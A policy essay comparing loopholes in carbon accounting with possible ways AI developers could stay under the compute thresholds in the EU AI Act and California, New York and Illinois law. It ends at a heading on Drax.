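# How carbon accounting has been gamed, and what that means for AI rules based on compute or benchmark scores

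## What carbon accounts and AI thresholds measure

Carbon accounting means counting greenhouse gas emissions and assigning them to an entity such as a country, company or power station. Governments need these counts to limit emissions, tax them and check promises to cut them. The European Union and several American states now also attach legal duties to the amount of computation used to train an AI model, and some people would like to attach duties to benchmark scores. Companies and governments have found many ways to improve their carbon numbers without reducing emissions. Whether the AI measures can be gamed in the same ways depends first on what each one counts.

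### The tonne and its four accounts

Carbon accounts add up different greenhouse gases in tonnes of CO2 equivalent (tCO2e). Accountants multiply the mass of each gas by a factor for how strongly it warms the planet compared with CO2, usually over 100 years. In their reports to the United Nations, countries use a factor of 28 for methane, so a tonne of methane counts as 28 tCO2e.

Those tonnes appear in four kinds of account. A national inventory lists the emissions from a country's territory over a year. Statisticians calculate most of these figures, because nobody can meter every chimney and exhaust pipe. They multiply a quantity, such as the tonnes of coal a country burns, by an emission factor, in this case the CO2 that a tonne of coal gives off.

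A corporate inventory does the same for a company. Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private standard that sorts emissions into three "scopes": those from the company's own chimneys and vehicles (scope 1), those from generating the electricity it buys (scope 2), and all others from its supply chain and the use of its products (scope 3). By design, the same tonne can appear in several inventories. For example, a power station's emissions count as scope 1 for the company that runs it and scope 2 for the companies that buy its electricity.

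In a capped trading scheme, such as the one the EU has run since 2005, the regulator issues a limited number of allowances. Every plant in the scheme must hand in one allowance for each tonne it emits, and it can buy allowances from plants that have some to spare. A plant can therefore save money by undercounting its emissions.

An offset credit is a certificate for one tonne of greenhouse gas that a project claims to have avoided or removed, which the buyer counts against its own emissions. The project's developer calculates the number of credits by estimating a baseline, meaning the emissions that would have occurred without the project, and subtracting the actual emissions. With a baseline of 100,000 tonnes and actual emissions of 60,000, the project earns 40,000 credits. If emissions without the project would really have been 70,000 tonnes, 30,000 of those credits represent no real reduction.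 The rules also require additionality, meaning that the reduction would not have happened without the payment. Unlike the first three accounts, which cover gas that was emitted, offset credits depend on a baseline that nobody can observe.

### Counting the computation in a training run

The AI counterpart of the tonne is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. It is easy to confuse with chip speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. Chip speed would then be the car's speed.

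For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the numerical values inside the model that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

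Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For models that route each token through only part of the network, P counts only the parameters used for each token, so such a model can be very large and still need only a modest amount of compute to train.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers have used for training, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about a thousand A100s a year, and 10^26 FLOP would take about ten thousand. Real training runs fall short of the rated speed, so they need more chips or more time.

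Heim and Koessler think training compute is the best number regulators have for a first sorting of models. A developer can calculate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and amount of data. A company that rents out the chips can confirm it without seeing the developer's secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Other measures, such as tests of what a model can do, measure the danger more directly, but they are much harder to carry out and mostly have to wait until the model exists. Heim and Koessler concede, however, that there is no standard method for measuring training compute yet.

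### The thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The main European one is in the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and a model with such capabilities is classified as a model "with systemic risk". Whether a model exceeds the threshold depends partly on which activities count toward the cumulative total.

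A less rigid threshold is a hundred times lower, at 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use it to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission explains in its questions and answers that developers typically use this much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset, which would be some 17 trillion tokens by the formula above. The guidelines are not legally binding, and they allow exceptions. A narrow model above the threshold may not count as general-purpose, while a versatile model below it may.

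American states have largely copied one another's definitions. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its 2026 amended form, uses the same two definitions. The original New York bill instead paired the compute threshold with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315,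 also uses California's numbers.

These laws take effect at different times. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, according to *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for New York's act, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the same date for Illinois's, with many of the duties following in 2028. In Europe, an amending law of July 2026 postponed parts of the AI Act but not the duties for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

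| Rule | Compute line | Revenue condition | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | above 10^25 FLOP: presumption of systemic risk | none | duties since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before the first date have until 2 August 2027 |
| EU guidelines | above 10^23 FLOP, with language, image or video output: indicative mark of a general-purpose model | none | published July 2025, not binding |
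| California SB 53 | above 10^26 operations: frontier model | above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | above 10^26 operations: frontier model | above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | above 10^26 operations: frontier model | above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | signed 6 July 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027, many duties from 2028 |

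A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology bars certain deals involving AI systems above 10^25 FLOP and requires notice of others above 10^23, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe, but its duties fall on investors rather than developers. It is unclear whether South Korea has adopted its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the figure is treated here as a proposal. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports the figure from the ministry's notice of a draft decree. The law and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026, but Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) records that the signed decree left out the safety provisions the ministry had announced.

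Crossing a threshold brings additional legal duties. In the EU, the provider of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider may argue in its notification that the model is harmless, and the Commission then decides. In California, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines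 as a material risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. New York shortens the incident deadline to 72 hours and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a state office, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois bill adds a yearly independent audit from 2028.

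None of these laws caps compute, so the incentives differ from those of an emissions cap. In a trading scheme, a plant must surrender an allowance for every tonne it emits, so it gains from hiding any tonne. Under a compute threshold, a developer gains from undercounting only if that brings the total below the threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could gain a good deal by taking a tenth off the count, but one planning 5 × 10^26 would gain nothing. In the three states, a developer with revenue below $500 million a year also escapes the heavier duties, however much compute it uses.

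A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark threshold would impose duties or safeguards on any model that scores above a certain level. A law might require extra security for any model that gets 70% of a set of expert virology questions right. Article 51 leaves room for this by listing "indicators and benchmarks" among the means of judging a model's capabilities. A recital of the act, in the version that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, states that such benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of capability and systemic risk. But the article's only numerical threshold is for training compute, at 10^25 floating-point operations. In California, large developers choose their own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must describe them.

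### A cause and an indicator

A tonne of CO2 warms the planet by about the same amount no matter who emits it or where, so a complete and honest emissions inventory measures what climate policy is trying to reduce. AI regulators count FLOP, which are harmless in themselves, because models trained with more of them tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage.

Each step in that reasoning is less predictable than the one before. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a smooth relation between training compute and loss, a measure of the errors in a model's predictions. Capabilities, the tasks a model can carry out, follow less predictably. During the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, early versions could do almost no arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing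 scoring and that the underlying skill grows steadily, but this may not reassure a regulator who cares whether the answer is right. Whether capabilities lead to harm depends on who uses the model, for what, and with what safeguards. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They would use a threshold only as a first filter, with closer tests to decide what a developer must then do.

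A carbon rule goes wrong mostly when someone omits emissions, puts them in the wrong account or invents a reduction. An AI rule based on compute can go wrong in the same ways, but it can also go wrong when all the compute is counted correctly. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, made this objection in September 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, writing that smaller, specialised models could pose similar or greater risks. SB 53 became law a year later with a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. Anthropic, an AI developer that endorsed SB 53, called that figure "an acceptable starting point" but added that it might not cover some powerful models.

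The contrast with carbon does not fully hold for offset credits. The tonnes on a credit depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the offset project, while a developer's own computers can log the operations they perform. FLOPs are much easier to count than offset tonnes, although the tonnes are much closer to the policy's goal.

### Gaming, drift and error

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. This is known as Goodhart's law, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A number may have tracked an aim for years, but before it carried consequences, nobody had a reason to change the number without advancing the aim.

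Metrics can fail through gaming, drift or honest error, and people often blame Goodhart's law for all three. Metric gaming is improving a reported number, or staying under a limit, without making the real-world change the number is meant to reflect. A company that sells a coal plant to a rival to report lower emissions is gaming its inventory, since the plant burns as much coal as before. Drift occurs when a metric stops tracking its aim because of ordinary change, without anyone trying to exploit it. An emission factor for electricity becomes outdated as wind farms replace coal plants, as does a compute threshold when engineers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Honest error is an unintentional mistake in measurement, such as an inventory that assumes pipelines leak 1% of their gas when they leak 2%, or two engineers counting the same training run differently because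 they lack a standard method.

Gaming requires tighter definitions and penalties, drift requires a new number, and error requires better instruments. But outsiders may not be able to tell the three apart. A developer may stop training a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid the law or because it ran out of money.

Staying under a limit is not always gaming. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to cheat on because a developer who trains with less of it will generally get a weaker, less dangerous model. Such a developer has served the law's purpose, as a factory does when it burns less coal. They assume a given architecture and training algorithm, so their argument fails when a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry, however, that developers might stop training just below the threshold and release models that are more error-prone and more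 harmful as a result. They offer this as a scenario and name no developer that has done it.

### When a carbon failure carries over

A failure in carbon accounting is a warning for AI law only if the same thing can happen there. Three questions, in this order, settle how seriously to take it:

1. Does the AI rule contain the same gap?
2. Would someone gain by using it?
3. Has anyone been seen to use it?

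The first question can be answered by reading the law. The answer is yes only if we can identify the definition, exemption or omission that would let a model avoid the rule, because a resemblance between two policies proves little.

The second requires a specific developer who would save something specific. Avoiding a two-page transparency report is worth very little compared with the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Avoiding an annual audit, a published safety framework and a regulator's attention may be worth more, but a developer far above the threshold cannot avoid any of them by slightly reducing its compute. A gap that benefits nobody may still matter, but as drift or error rather than gaming.

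The third question is whether there is a documented case in which a developer used the gap and escaped the duty as a result. A model below a threshold counts only if there is some evidence of why it is there. For now, a "no" is weak evidence that a rule is safe from gaming, because the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, New York's and Illinois' acts have not yet taken effect, and few leading developers publish their training compute. By contrast, the EU's carbon market has been open to inspection, and to abuse, since 2005.

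## Deciding what to count: corporate inventories and training compute

Two honest accountants can reach very different emissions totals for the same company, because each must first decide which activities belong to it. Anyone adding up the compute that went into an AI model faces the same decision. Carbon accountants have argued about it for over twenty years, which has given companies time to learn which answers suit them.

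### Where a company ends

An oil company might have refineries that emit 500,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year. It also owns 30% of a gas field that it runs, which emits 1 million tonnes, and 60% of another that a partner runs, which emits 2 million. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol lets the company choose how to draw its boundary. If it goes by ownership, it counts its share of each field, for a total of 0.5 + 0.3 + 1.2 = 2 million tonnes. If it goes by operational control, it counts all of the field it runs and none of the other, for a total of 1.5 million. The company could therefore report a quarter less by switching from ownership to operational control, without changing anything at either field.

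Emissions can also go unreported when two companies share a field but count differently. Suppose the company running the field owns 30% of it and counts by ownership, while its partner owns the other 70% and counts by control. The operator reports 30% of the field's emissions and the partner reports none, so the remaining 70% appear in neither company's scope 1. The partner could list its share under scope 3, as an investment, but the Protocol's basic corporate standard makes scope 3 optional.

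Companies can also move emissions between scopes. If a retailer sells its lorries to a haulage firm and then hires the firm to make its deliveries, the diesel emissions move from scope 1 to scope 3, though the lorries burn as much fuel as before. For oil companies, scope 3 is far larger than scopes 1 and 2 because it includes the emissions from burning the oil they sell. Burning a barrel releases about 0.43 tonnes of CO2, so if the imagined company sells 20 million barrels a year, its customers emit about 8.6 million tonnes, more than four times the company's own total on either method. A target that covers only scopes 1 and 2 leaves out these emissions.

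None of this has to be dishonest. Retailers outsource deliveries to save money, and someone who knows where a company drew its boundary can interpret the total. It becomes a problem when a company sets its climate target for whichever total is easiest to shrink.

### Clean electricity on paper

The choice of method makes the biggest difference for electricity. If a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year on a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, its "location-based" scope 2 figure is the product of the two, or 40,000 tonnes.

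A data centre's "market-based" emissions figure depends on the electricity purchases it can document. For each megawatt-hour that a wind or solar farm generates, the owner receives a renewable energy certificate, which it can sell separately from the electricity. If a data centre uses 100,000 megawatt-hours and buys 100,000 certificates, its market-based emissions are zero, although it still draws the same power from the same grid. The certificates may come from a distant wind farm that has been running for ten years and would have kept running without the sale. To avoid double counting, other customers should use an emission factor that excludes the wind power covered by those certificates. Many use the ordinary grid average instead, so both they and the data centre count the same wind power.

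Since 2015 the Protocol has required companies with access to such certificates or contracts to report both figures, but a company can use the lower one for its target. *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Bjørn, Lloyd, Brander and colleagues, 2022) examined 115 companies that had set targets meant to match the Paris Agreement. Between 2015 and 2019, the companies' reported emissions from purchased electricity fell by about 31%. Excluding the certificates, they fell by about 10%, which was no longer fast enough for the 1.5 °C goal. If the trend continued, 42% of the companies' promised scope 2 cuts would not happen in the real world.

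Bjørn and colleagues assume that buying certificates does not lead anyone to build more wind or solar farms, as earlier studies had suggested. That assumption is less safe for long-term contracts to buy a new wind farm's output, since the developer may need such a contract to get a loan. Microsoft uses many of these contracts. For its 2023 financial year, it reported scope 2 emissions of about 8.1 million tonnes by location and about 0.4 million by market, a twentyfold difference. Some of that gap may reflect wind and solar farms that Microsoft helped get built, but the two figures don't show how much.

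The Protocol is now revising its scope 2 rules. In a consultation that ran from October 2025 to January 2026, it proposed that companies match their certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, and buy them only from generators that could plausibly supply their grid. A data centre could no longer cover its night-time use with certificates from a solar farm. But the solar farm would not have to be new, so a company could still pay for power that would have existed anyway. Google has backed hourly matching, while Amazon and Meta have backed a rival approach that credits a company for the emissions its purchases avoid on any grid. The 2015 rules apply until the new standard is finished, which the Protocol's consultation timetable scheduled for 2027.

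### Selling the oil field

An oil company can also cut its inventory by selling a field. In 2021 Shell, Eni and TotalEnergies sold their stakes in Umuechem, an oil field in Nigeria, to a private-equity-backed operator. The sale removed the field's emissions from their inventories. In *Transferred Emissions* (2022), the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, used satellite data to show that flaring (burning off unwanted gas) rose sharply after the sale.

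The Protocol partly corrects for the sale of polluting assets. Suppose a company emitted 10 million tonnes in its base year, the year it measures progress from, and then sells a field that emits 2 million. Its emissions fall to 8 million, an apparent cut of 20%. Under the Protocol, the company also removes the field from its base year, which lowers that figure to 8 million and the cut to zero. This works well for companies that follow it, but a company can still set a target with a fixed base year, and its yearly total falls either way.

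### What goes into 10^25 FLOP

The EU's nearest equivalent to an accounting standard for compute is an annex to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also set the 10^23 FLOP mark. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities.

This includes pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from a large amount of text, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm strengthens the behavior that scored well. Compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by a model) counts if the data is not public, including compute for any samples the developer discards. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the developer has to count all 100,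 because it could not have picked those ten without the rest. When a developer merges several models by combining their weights, the compute that trained those weights also counts.

The developer can leave out evaluations, which measure a model without improving it, and experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something. It can also leave out the training of teacher models used in distillation and of reward models, which score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. Recomputation, where chips repeat a calculation to avoid storing the result, does not count. Generating synthetic data that anyone can download does not count either, because a developer may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text.

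For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission uses a narrower count that includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The same model can therefore have two official compute totals, much as a data centre has two official emissions figures. But the developer cannot choose which total to use, because each threshold has its own counting rule.

The lower threshold changed with the choice of example models. In its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, suggested 10^22 FLOP, based on the compute developers typically used to train models with a billion parameters. In the final guidelines, the Commission excluded models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, and the typical figure rose tenfold.

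### Three other ways to count

In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) propose what they call inclusion by default. Despite the name, they would count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They would exclude everything else, including failed experiments and most synthetic data.

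The condition about the model's current state matters a great deal in some kinds of training. The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training steps would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count the self-play because the moves were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them. They leave out ordinary synthetic data because another developer could reuse it, as they could a book. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with the AI Act, where a recital lists synthetic data generation as something to count.

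Erben and colleagues also disagree with the Commission about how to count compute when a developer combines existing models into one. Suppose a developer takes ten models, each trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and combines them into a network that sends each token to only a few of them. The Commission's rule counts the compute used to train all ten, so the new model's total is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, which would keep the new model below the threshold, because they argue that such a network mostly pools abilities its parts already had. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way, but they know of nobody doing so and would change the rule if it happened.

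The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models, proposed its own counting rules in *Issue Brief: Measuring Training Compute* (2024). The brief would leave out recomputation. It would also leave out any version of a model that the developer discards, on the grounds that the final model does not explicitly contain anything from it. Shortcuts would be acceptable if they changed the total by less than 5%. A developer that makes several variants of one model that all exceed a threshold would have to report only the best one in a given period, such as six months.

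Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object to the Forum's approach. They would count everything a project spends, except for open resources that already existed and work done only to reduce risks to society. They would also require the developer to itemise its report so that a regulator could see how much it spent on each activity.

The dispute over whether to count failed experiments matters most because they use so much compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that final runs made up less than half of that spending at the companies it examined. Much of the rest goes to finding out what works. A developer that tries twenty training recipes on small models and uses the best one for its final run has a better model because it tested the other nineteen, even though the final model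 contains none of their parameters.

But it is hard to say which model the nineteen experiments belong to. Their lessons may improve every model the company trains for years, and its competitors' models too once the researchers publish or change jobs. If the company has three models in development, it could assign the experiments to the largest, which is above the threshold anyway, and keep the other two below it. Counting everything would close one loophole but open this one, unless the rule also specified how to divide shared work. Itemised reports seem better, because they would let a regulator see the experiments without having to decide which model's total should include them.

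### What industry wanted left out

In June 2025, between the Commission's consultation and its final guidelines, Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economics ministry in Berlin a paper called *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. Microsoft asked the EU to stop requiring developers to track compute used for synthetic data, and to raise the threshold for systemic risk to 10^26 FLOP. The German parliament's lobbying register, the Lobbyregister, lists the paper under *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026).

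Microsoft argued that developers rarely use all of a synthetic dataset in the final training mix, and that they cannot isolate the compute used to generate the part they keep. The first point is true but is a weak reason to exclude that compute, since developers have to generate the discarded samples to find the good ones. The second is more persuasive for old datasets, or for data bought from another company, than for a large batch that a developer generates on its own chips for a particular model. The Commission kept synthetic data in the count.

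Microsoft also objected to adding an existing model's compute to that of a later modification. It warned that a company with a model just below 10^25 FLOP might skip a small safety improvement to avoid crossing the threshold. The same could happen under any rule that counts the compute used for safety improvements.

The Business Software Alliance's *BSA Warns EU's GPAI Models Guidelines Create Uncertainty, Not Clarity* (2025) went further and criticized any reliance on a rigid compute threshold, arguing that it could misidentify which companies the law covers.

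### One model, three totals

To see how much these disagreements matter, suppose a developer used 7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, including the model's attempts at the tasks. The developer used another 1.5 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data, 1 × 10^24 to train reward models, and 3 × 10^24 on failed experiments.

| Activity (× 10^24 FLOP) | Parameter updates only | Commission's rule for 10^25 | Everything |
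|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Private synthetic data | not counted | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reward models | not counted | not counted | 1 |
| Failed experiments | not counted | not counted | 3 |
| **Total** | **9** | **10.5** | **14.5** |

The narrowest count, roughly what Erben and colleagues propose, gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the model falls outside the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission's count gives 1.05 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Counting everything, as Casper, Bailey and Schreier would broadly prefer, gives 1.45 × 10^25. The model and its abilities are the same in all three columns. If the Commission had agreed to Microsoft's request about synthetic data, this developer would not have had to notify anyone.

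The developer could get a similar result without any change in the rules. If it put its synthetic data online before training, the data would be publicly accessible, and on a literal reading of the rules, the 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate it would no longer count. The model would be just as capable. This looks a lot like buying a renewable energy certificate, though the developer would probably give up more, since its competitors could train on the data too.

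The same problem would arise in California, where the threshold is 10^26, if every figure above were ten times larger. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but it does not mention synthetic data, reward models or experiments. A Californian developer could therefore argue for a total of 9 × 10^25, below the threshold, when the Commission's method would give 1.05 × 10^26.

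The method of measurement can matter as much as the choice of activities. A developer can estimate compute from the model's size and training data, or from its chips, by multiplying their number, running time, rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A difference that large would turn 9 × 10^24 into 1.26 × 10^25. The Commission's 30% tolerance for error is also wider than the gap between 9 × 10^24 and 10.5 × 10^24. Outsiders who check a developer's figure may use another convention. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of models, records fine-tuning compute separately from the training total.

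Counting rules will matter more as developers do more of their training after pre-training, the first stage. Erben and colleagues estimate that one kind of fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. For DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, work after pre-training used about 20% of the total compute.

### How far the carbon failure carries over

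The AI rules have the same gap. The Commission's count excludes reward models, experiments and public synthetic data, all of which can make a model more capable, and California's definition is even more open to argument. The Commission's approach is better than carbon accounting in one respect. When an oil company sells a field, the emissions leave its inventory, but the compute used to produce a set of weights still counts when another developer builds them into a new model.

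Only developers close to a threshold, like the one in the example, could gain from reclassifying some of their compute. Doing so takes almost no effort and lets them avoid the extra duties that come with exceeding the threshold.

There is no documented case so far of a developer using these exclusions to stay below a threshold. Microsoft's request shows that at least one large company cares about the counting rule, but it asked openly and the Commission refused. The carbon record is much worse, because companies routinely use certificates to meet their targets, as the rules allow. The gap in the AI rules is easy to use, but only for developers near a threshold.

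## Exemptions by definition: wood burning and distilled models

A company can reduce its reported emissions by choosing its boundary carefully, but a power station that burns wood doesn't need to, because the inventory rules already count the CO2 from its chimney as zero. The European Commission has adopted a similar exemption for AI models that learn from other models. Both exemptions make sense if someone counts the omitted amount elsewhere.

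### Why wood smoke counts as zero

Countries compile their inventories using guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN scientific body. Under these guidelines a forest is a store of carbon, and felling it is a loss from the store. Suppose a timber company in the American state of Georgia fells trees that contain enough carbon to make 100 tonnes of CO2, and a British power station burns them:

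1. The United States records a loss of 100 tonnes in the land section of its inventory, when the trees come down.
2. The power station burns the wood and 100 tonnes of CO2 go up the chimney. Britain notes the figure in its inventory but leaves it out of the total.
3. If new trees grow in Georgia, the United States records the CO2 they absorb as a gain.

If Britain also counted the 100 tonnes, the two inventories would total 200 tonnes for 100 tonnes of gas. So Britain zero-rates the wood, which means it counts a real emission as zero where it occurs because a rule assigns that emission to another account. The IPCC has explained that this only prevents double counting and does not imply that burning wood is carbon neutral.

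### When the other account is empty

Zero-rating emissions from burning wood works only if someone counts the carbon lost from the forest and is held accountable for it. Searchinger, Hamburg, Melillo and colleagues (2009), in *Fixing a Critical Climate Accounting Error*, pointed out that the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty, had broken this condition. The protocol limited developed countries' emissions but still counted those from burning wood as zero. Developing countries had no limit, and the United States never ratified the treaty. A European power company could therefore burn wood from a forest cleared in a country without a limit and report a 100% cut in emissions compared with coal, while no government had to make up for the lost forest.

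The EU's trading scheme also counted CO2 from burning biomass as zero. Searchinger and colleagues cited a study that modelled the whole world using this rule while trying to keep CO2 below 450 parts per million. In the model, energy crops replaced nearly all the world's natural forests and savannahs by 2065. Searchinger's group proposed counting the CO2 at the chimney, whatever the fuel, and giving credit only for plant growth that would not have happened otherwise.

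Nearly every country set an emissions target under the 2015 Paris Agreement, and many of these targets include land use. But the United States, which supplies most of the wood burned at Britain's largest power station, left the agreement in January 2026. The EU has done more to account for its own land, with a target for its forests and soils to absorb a net 310 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2030.

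Even there, the land target binds governments, not the companies that burn the wood. A power company in the EU's trading scheme needs no allowances for burning wood that meets the EU's sustainability criteria. If an allowance costs €70 and coal power emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, switching from coal to wood saves the company €63 in allowances per megawatt-hour. If the forest shrinks as a result, its government has to make up for the lost carbon somewhere else.

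### How long the carbon takes to come back

Wood emits more CO2 than coal for the same amount of heat. The IPCC's standard factors are 112 kilograms per gigajoule for wood and about 95 for ordinary hard coal. A power station that turns 38% of its heat into electricity needs about 9.5 gigajoules of fuel per megawatt-hour, so it emits about 1,060 kilograms of CO2 if it burns wood and 900 if it burns coal. Drying the wood and pressing it into pellets adds more.

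Sterman, Siegel and Rooney-Varga (2018), in *Does replacing coal with wood lower CO2 emissions?*, modelled how CO2 in the air changes after a switch from coal to wood, using forests in the eastern United States. The switch raises CO2 at first, and regrowth then slowly removes the excess. The payback time, which is how long CO2 takes to fall back to the level it would have reached with coal, was 44 to 104 years for clear-cut forests, depending on the type of forest and provided the land stayed forest.

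An example with invented numbers shows why repayment takes so long. Suppose that burning the wood from one patch of forest releases 120 tonnes of CO2, including processing, and that the coal it replaces would have released 95. The debt starts at 25 tonnes. Over the next 50 years, the replanted trees absorb 65 tonnes, but the old trees would have absorbed 40 tonnes in that time if they had been left standing. The net gain from felling and replanting is therefore only 25 tonnes, so the debt takes the full 50 years to repay, after which wood is better than coal.

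A power station also needs new wood every year, so it emits more CO2 before regrowing trees have absorbed what it emitted earlier. Sterman and colleagues found that if the harvest kept growing as forecast, burning wood would raise CO2 for at least a century. Replacing natural hardwood forests with fast-growing pine raised CO2 further, because a mature plantation holds less carbon than a natural forest.

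The comparison with coal is also out of date in Britain, which closed its last coal power station in September 2024. If the wood in the example replaced gas, which might have released 40 tonnes, the debt would start at 80 tonnes instead of 25.

### The case for burning wood

Foresters object that nobody manages a forest one patch at a time. If an owner divides a forest into 50 equal plots and fells and replants one each year, growth on the other 49 replaces the carbon lost from the felled plot. The forest as a whole then holds the same amount of carbon every year, so there seems to be no debt to repay. In the American South, standing timber has increased for decades even as harvests have grown.

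This is a good reason not to judge the wood trade by a photograph of one clear-cut. But a stable forest can still mean a loss. If the 50 plots would have gained a million tonnes without the pellet trade, keeping them level leaves an extra million tonnes in the atmosphere. But if the owner would have sold the land for housing, the pellet trade may have saved the forest. The trade's effect, like that of offset credits, depends on a baseline that nobody can observe.

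Defenders have a stronger case for burning residues. Sawdust, bark and small branches would mostly rot or burn within a few years anyway, so burning them in a power station releases their CO2 only slightly earlier.

They also argue that demand for wood leads to more trees. Favero, Daigneault and Sohngen (2020), in *Forests: Carbon sequestration, biomass energy, or both?*, used an economic model in which higher wood prices encouraged landowners to plant more forest and manage it better, and expanding wood energy brought a net carbon benefit. But they added that an efficient policy would also reward landowners for the carbon in their forests, which the accounts leave out.

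This argument fits poorly with another that pellet companies often make, that pellets sell for too little to make anyone fell a tree. A price that low would probably not lead many people to plant trees either.

Together, these arguments support a low figure for some wood and a high one for the rest. A figure close to zero may be right for sawdust, but it isn't right for a whole tree from a slow-growing hardwood forest until many decades have passed, and the rules assign zero to both.

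### Drax

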